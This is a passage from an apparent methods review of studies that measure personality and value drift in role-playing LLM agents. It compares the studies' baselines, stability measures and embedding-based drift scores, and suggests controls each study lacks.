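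Another weakness is that five or six rounds of revision leave much more text in the prompt than a quick acceptance does. A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions largely avoids this problem. Agents from both kinds of work wrote short notes for future copies of themselves, and new agents received these notes before doing light work. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but notes from grinding sessions made the new agents' views more radical on average. Imas and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it uses the same survey, so the doubt about wording remains.

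### When an ordinary task changes the scores

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) told GPT-3.5 to play either a "creative" character (extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience) or an "analytical" one with the opposite traits. Each agent took a 44-item personality test, wrote a personal story of about 800 words and took the test again. Some agents wrote alone, while others first read a story by an agent of the other type.

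The creative agents' average scores hardly moved. The analytical agents' scores changed a great deal:

| Trait | Analytical, before | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after reading a creative agent's story and writing | Creative, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 11 | 21 | 18 | 41 |
| Conscientiousness | 18 | 32 | 26 | 37 |
| Openness | 15 | 29 | 22 | 47 |
| Extraversion | 15 | 17 | 17 | 35 |
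| Neuroticism | 13 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

The analytical agents' openness rose from 15 to 22 after they read a creative agent's story, but it rose to 29 when they wrote alone. Compared with writing alone, reading the story therefore lowered openness by 7 points. A before-and-after comparison without the agents that wrote alone would get the direction of the effect wrong, suggesting that creative partners had raised openness. Frisch and Giulianelli conclude that the analytical agents were inconsistent, not that they were becoming more like their partners.

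Comparison with the writing-alone group removes any effect of repeating the test, as long as that effect is the same in both groups. The comparison doesn't explain why writing a story changed the scores so much. The model may have written a warm, thoughtful story and then answered as the person who had written it. Or a one-sentence description of the character may have had less influence once 800 words followed it. Giving a third group 800 words of neutral text by someone else before the second test could separate these explanations. If that group's scores rose just as much, writing about oneself would not be the cause.

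The baseline is also suspect for neuroticism. The creative agents' prompt described them as neurotic, yet they averaged only 16 on that trait, close to the 13 of the agents described as emotionally stable. A later change in their score would be weak evidence of whether they kept their assigned character, because they had never shown the neuroticism it included.

Frisch and Giulianelli report every trait separately, which matters because a total can hide which traits changed. In the budget discussions that Zheng and colleagues ran, total drift was nearly the same in both scenarios, but the traits that changed most were different. When they repeated the questionnaire at a temperature of zero, the main changes were increases in extraversion (0.34) and neuroticism (0.40) in the community-grant scenario, and decreases in agreeableness (0.23) and openness (0.31) in the workforce scenario.

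### Rank-order and within-person stability

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues looked for value change under conditions that should produce none. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people. Each character exchanged a few messages with a simulated user about a grammar correction, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or a game of chess. It then answered each item of Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation.

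Kovač and colleagues borrowed two measures from studies of people. The first, rank-order stability, shows whether characters keep their positions relative to one another on a given value. For example, if Ines scores higher on benevolence than Maria after talking about chess, it shows whether she still does after talking about poetry. The researchers correlated all the characters' scores on a value after one conversation with their scores after another, then averaged these correlations over every pair of topics and all ten values.

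Within-person stability, also called ipsative stability, is the extent to which one character's values keep their order across conversations. For example, Ines might put benevolence above security and security above power after each of two conversations. To measure this stability, one correlates her ten scores after the first conversation with her ten scores after the second.

Neither measure detects every kind of change. If the thefts in Ines's town lowered everyone's benevolence score by exactly one point, rank-order stability would still be a perfect 1. Within-person stability can stay high even if all the residents come to share one profile and the differences between them disappear.

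With Tolkien's characters, rank-order stability was 0.43 for the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and 0.15 and 0.20 for two versions of GPT-3.5. With famous people, the best figure was 0.50. Two studies of real people found 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Within-person stability reached 0.84 for models with no assigned character, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the same two studies of real people.

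Kovač and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the models, since a chat about chess is a much smaller disturbance than two or eight years of growing up. But their method could work against the models, because they listed the six answers in random order and took the most probable letter, which leaves room for biases towards certain letters or positions. Such biases add noise and lower the correlation if the order differs between two conversations, but they can repeat and raise it if the order is the same.

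The missing figure is the correlation between two runs on the same topic, each with its own random answer orders. It would show how stable the scores are when the topic doesn't change. A standard correction for noise then gives

corrected stability = correlation between topics / correlation between repeats on one topic

If repeats correlated at 0.6, the best model's 0.43 would become 0.72, and much of the instability would come from the way the researchers asked. If repeats correlated at 0.95, the corrected figure would be 0.45, and most of the instability would come from the topics. The human figures would need the same correction because they contain noise too. The researchers ran everything with five random seeds, so they should be able to calculate this from their existing data.

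Their results for longer conversations are harder to attribute to the questions. Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the number of messages grew from 3 to 43, although the questionnaire procedure stayed the same. Within-person stability stayed about level, and the characters' profiles moved towards the one the model gave without a character. Random noise would not move every character towards the same profile. A team can check a newer model the same way by interviewing it without a character and testing whether its agents' answers drift towards the ones it gave.

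### Low drift from a poor starting point

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, inferred values from conversations rather than from before-and-after interviews like those in the Lyfe Agents study. They based about 1,200 agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them hold about 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers, remote work and the retirement age. Each agent's prompt described its position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular-rational values, such as science and autonomy. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and creativity.

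A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, then placed each agent on both scales twice, once based on what it wrote in its first two conversations and once based on everything it had written. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, an agent counted as faithful if its first two conversations clearly expressed its assigned values. It counted as having drifted if its overall position differed from its early one.

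| Model playing the agents | Faithful at the start | Drifted, of all agents | Drifted, of faithful agents (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 20% |

The drift figures in the third column include agents that never expressed their assigned values. For example, an agent with secular values in its prompt that argues for tradition in every conversation counts as having no drift. More than half of the agents had this kind of problem at the start, so the low figures are not evidence that agents keep their values. A better measure is the share of agents that began with the right values and then lost them. The last column gives the upper limit of that share, assuming all the drift occurred among those agents. For Gemma, the true share could be as high as one in five.

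The researchers' measure of drift also tends to understate it. The judge labelled the early conversations and the whole history in a single reply, so the early label could influence the overall one. The two labels are also partly based on the same evidence, since the first two conversations make up about a third of the average agent's history.

The baseline is uncertain because the judge's assessments only partly matched people's. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was much higher with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate.

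Some of the failures may also reflect the topics the agents discussed. The largest shift in all three models was from traditional values with a balanced position on the second scale to traditional values with an emphasis on survival. Atif and colleagues attribute this to a tendency in the models. But the topic can act like a leading question. Someone discussing unemployment benefits or fair crop prices has good reason to mention economic security, whatever their values, and a judge could take that as a survival orientation.

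The instructions raised the subject of change directly by asking each agent, before every reply, to consider whether the discussion "warrants a deeper examination of your values". The agent could incorporate some of the other person's values, explore them while keeping its own, dismiss them or remain undecided. After each conversation, a model also rated the effect on both scales, from "strong reinforcement" to "strong shift". Later prompts included these reflections and ratings. As in MicroVerse, other wording discouraged change by describing values as "deeply ingrained". Without a version that leaves out both kinds of cue, it isn't clear whether the instructions increased or reduced the drift.

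One comparison in the study helps explain the poor baseline. For 82 agents, the researchers removed all personal details and left only the assigned values. Under the strict rule, the share of faithful agents rose to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Gemini, but only to 39 per cent for Gemma. The personal details had apparently interfered with the assigned values. Drift was slightly higher than in the full study, at 3.7 to 8.5 per cent, but that is only three to seven agents.

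To check how much the agents really drifted, the judge could rate an early and a late conversation on the same topic in separate calls, without seeing the agent's profile or any sign of which conversation came first. Each agent had about six conversations, each on one of three topics, so many suitable pairs should already exist.

### When rephrasing counts as drift

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used open questions and had a program compare the answers. Their system generates conversations between a "client" with an assigned persona and a "responder". They asked the client three fixed questions before the conversation and again at set points during it:

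- what values or principles guide its decisions "in this situation";
- how it usually copes with stress or uncertainty;
- what motivates it at its current stage of life.

They asked these in separate calls, so the questions and answers never entered the conversation. An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of numbers, as Lyfe Agents does with memories. The drift score is

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one

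Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so identical answers have a drift of 0.

Rewording an answer also changes the drift score, even when the value stays the same. "I try to be there for my friends" and "The people I'm close to can count on me" express much the same value, but the drift score between them would not be zero. Luo and Laban's argument for the measure depends on the assumption that embeddings change little under paraphrase. The score can also miss a real change. "I would drop everything for a friend" and "I wouldn't drop everything for a friend" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model might place them close together. The words "in this situation" also make a new answer more likely once the conversation has created a new situation.

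These problems matter less for the main experiment, which showed the client its conversation history either as an ordinary labelled transcript or with each line marked as the client's own or its partner's. The second format lowered average drift for all three questions in all three models, by 0.006 to 0.042, and eight of the nine differences were statistically clear. Any rephrasing that is equally common under both formats cancels out of these differences.

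Luo and Laban also have evidence that doesn't rely on embeddings. Human annotators looked for conversations in which one agent took over its partner's role, such as a client who began giving advice. They found this in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new format. The new format therefore probably keeps agents in character, although the drift scores alone could not establish this.

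Drift scores need two reference points to support a claim about how far an agent's values have moved. The researchers could ask a model to reword each first answer without changing its meaning, and collect answers from a persona with opposite values. If the reworded answers average a drift of 0.15 and the opposite ones 0.35, a score of 0.17 would be barely distinguishable from rephrasing, while a score of 0.30 would justify a closer reading of the answers.

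### The studies side by side

| Study | Comparison without the experience | Earlier questions kept out of memory | More than one wording | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | Light work, but with less text | Yes, asked only once | No | A reversed survey without labour vocabulary |
| Frisch and Giulianelli | Writing alone | Unclear | No, though some items are reversed | Neutral text of equal length before the second test |
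| Kovač and colleagues | All topics unrelated to values | Yes | No, only shuffled answer options | Repeats on the same topic |
| Atif and colleagues | None | No, reflections on values are stored | No fixed questions | Separate, blind ratings of early and late conversations on one topic |
| Luo and Laban | None, only two history formats | Yes | No | Reworded and opposite answers as reference points |
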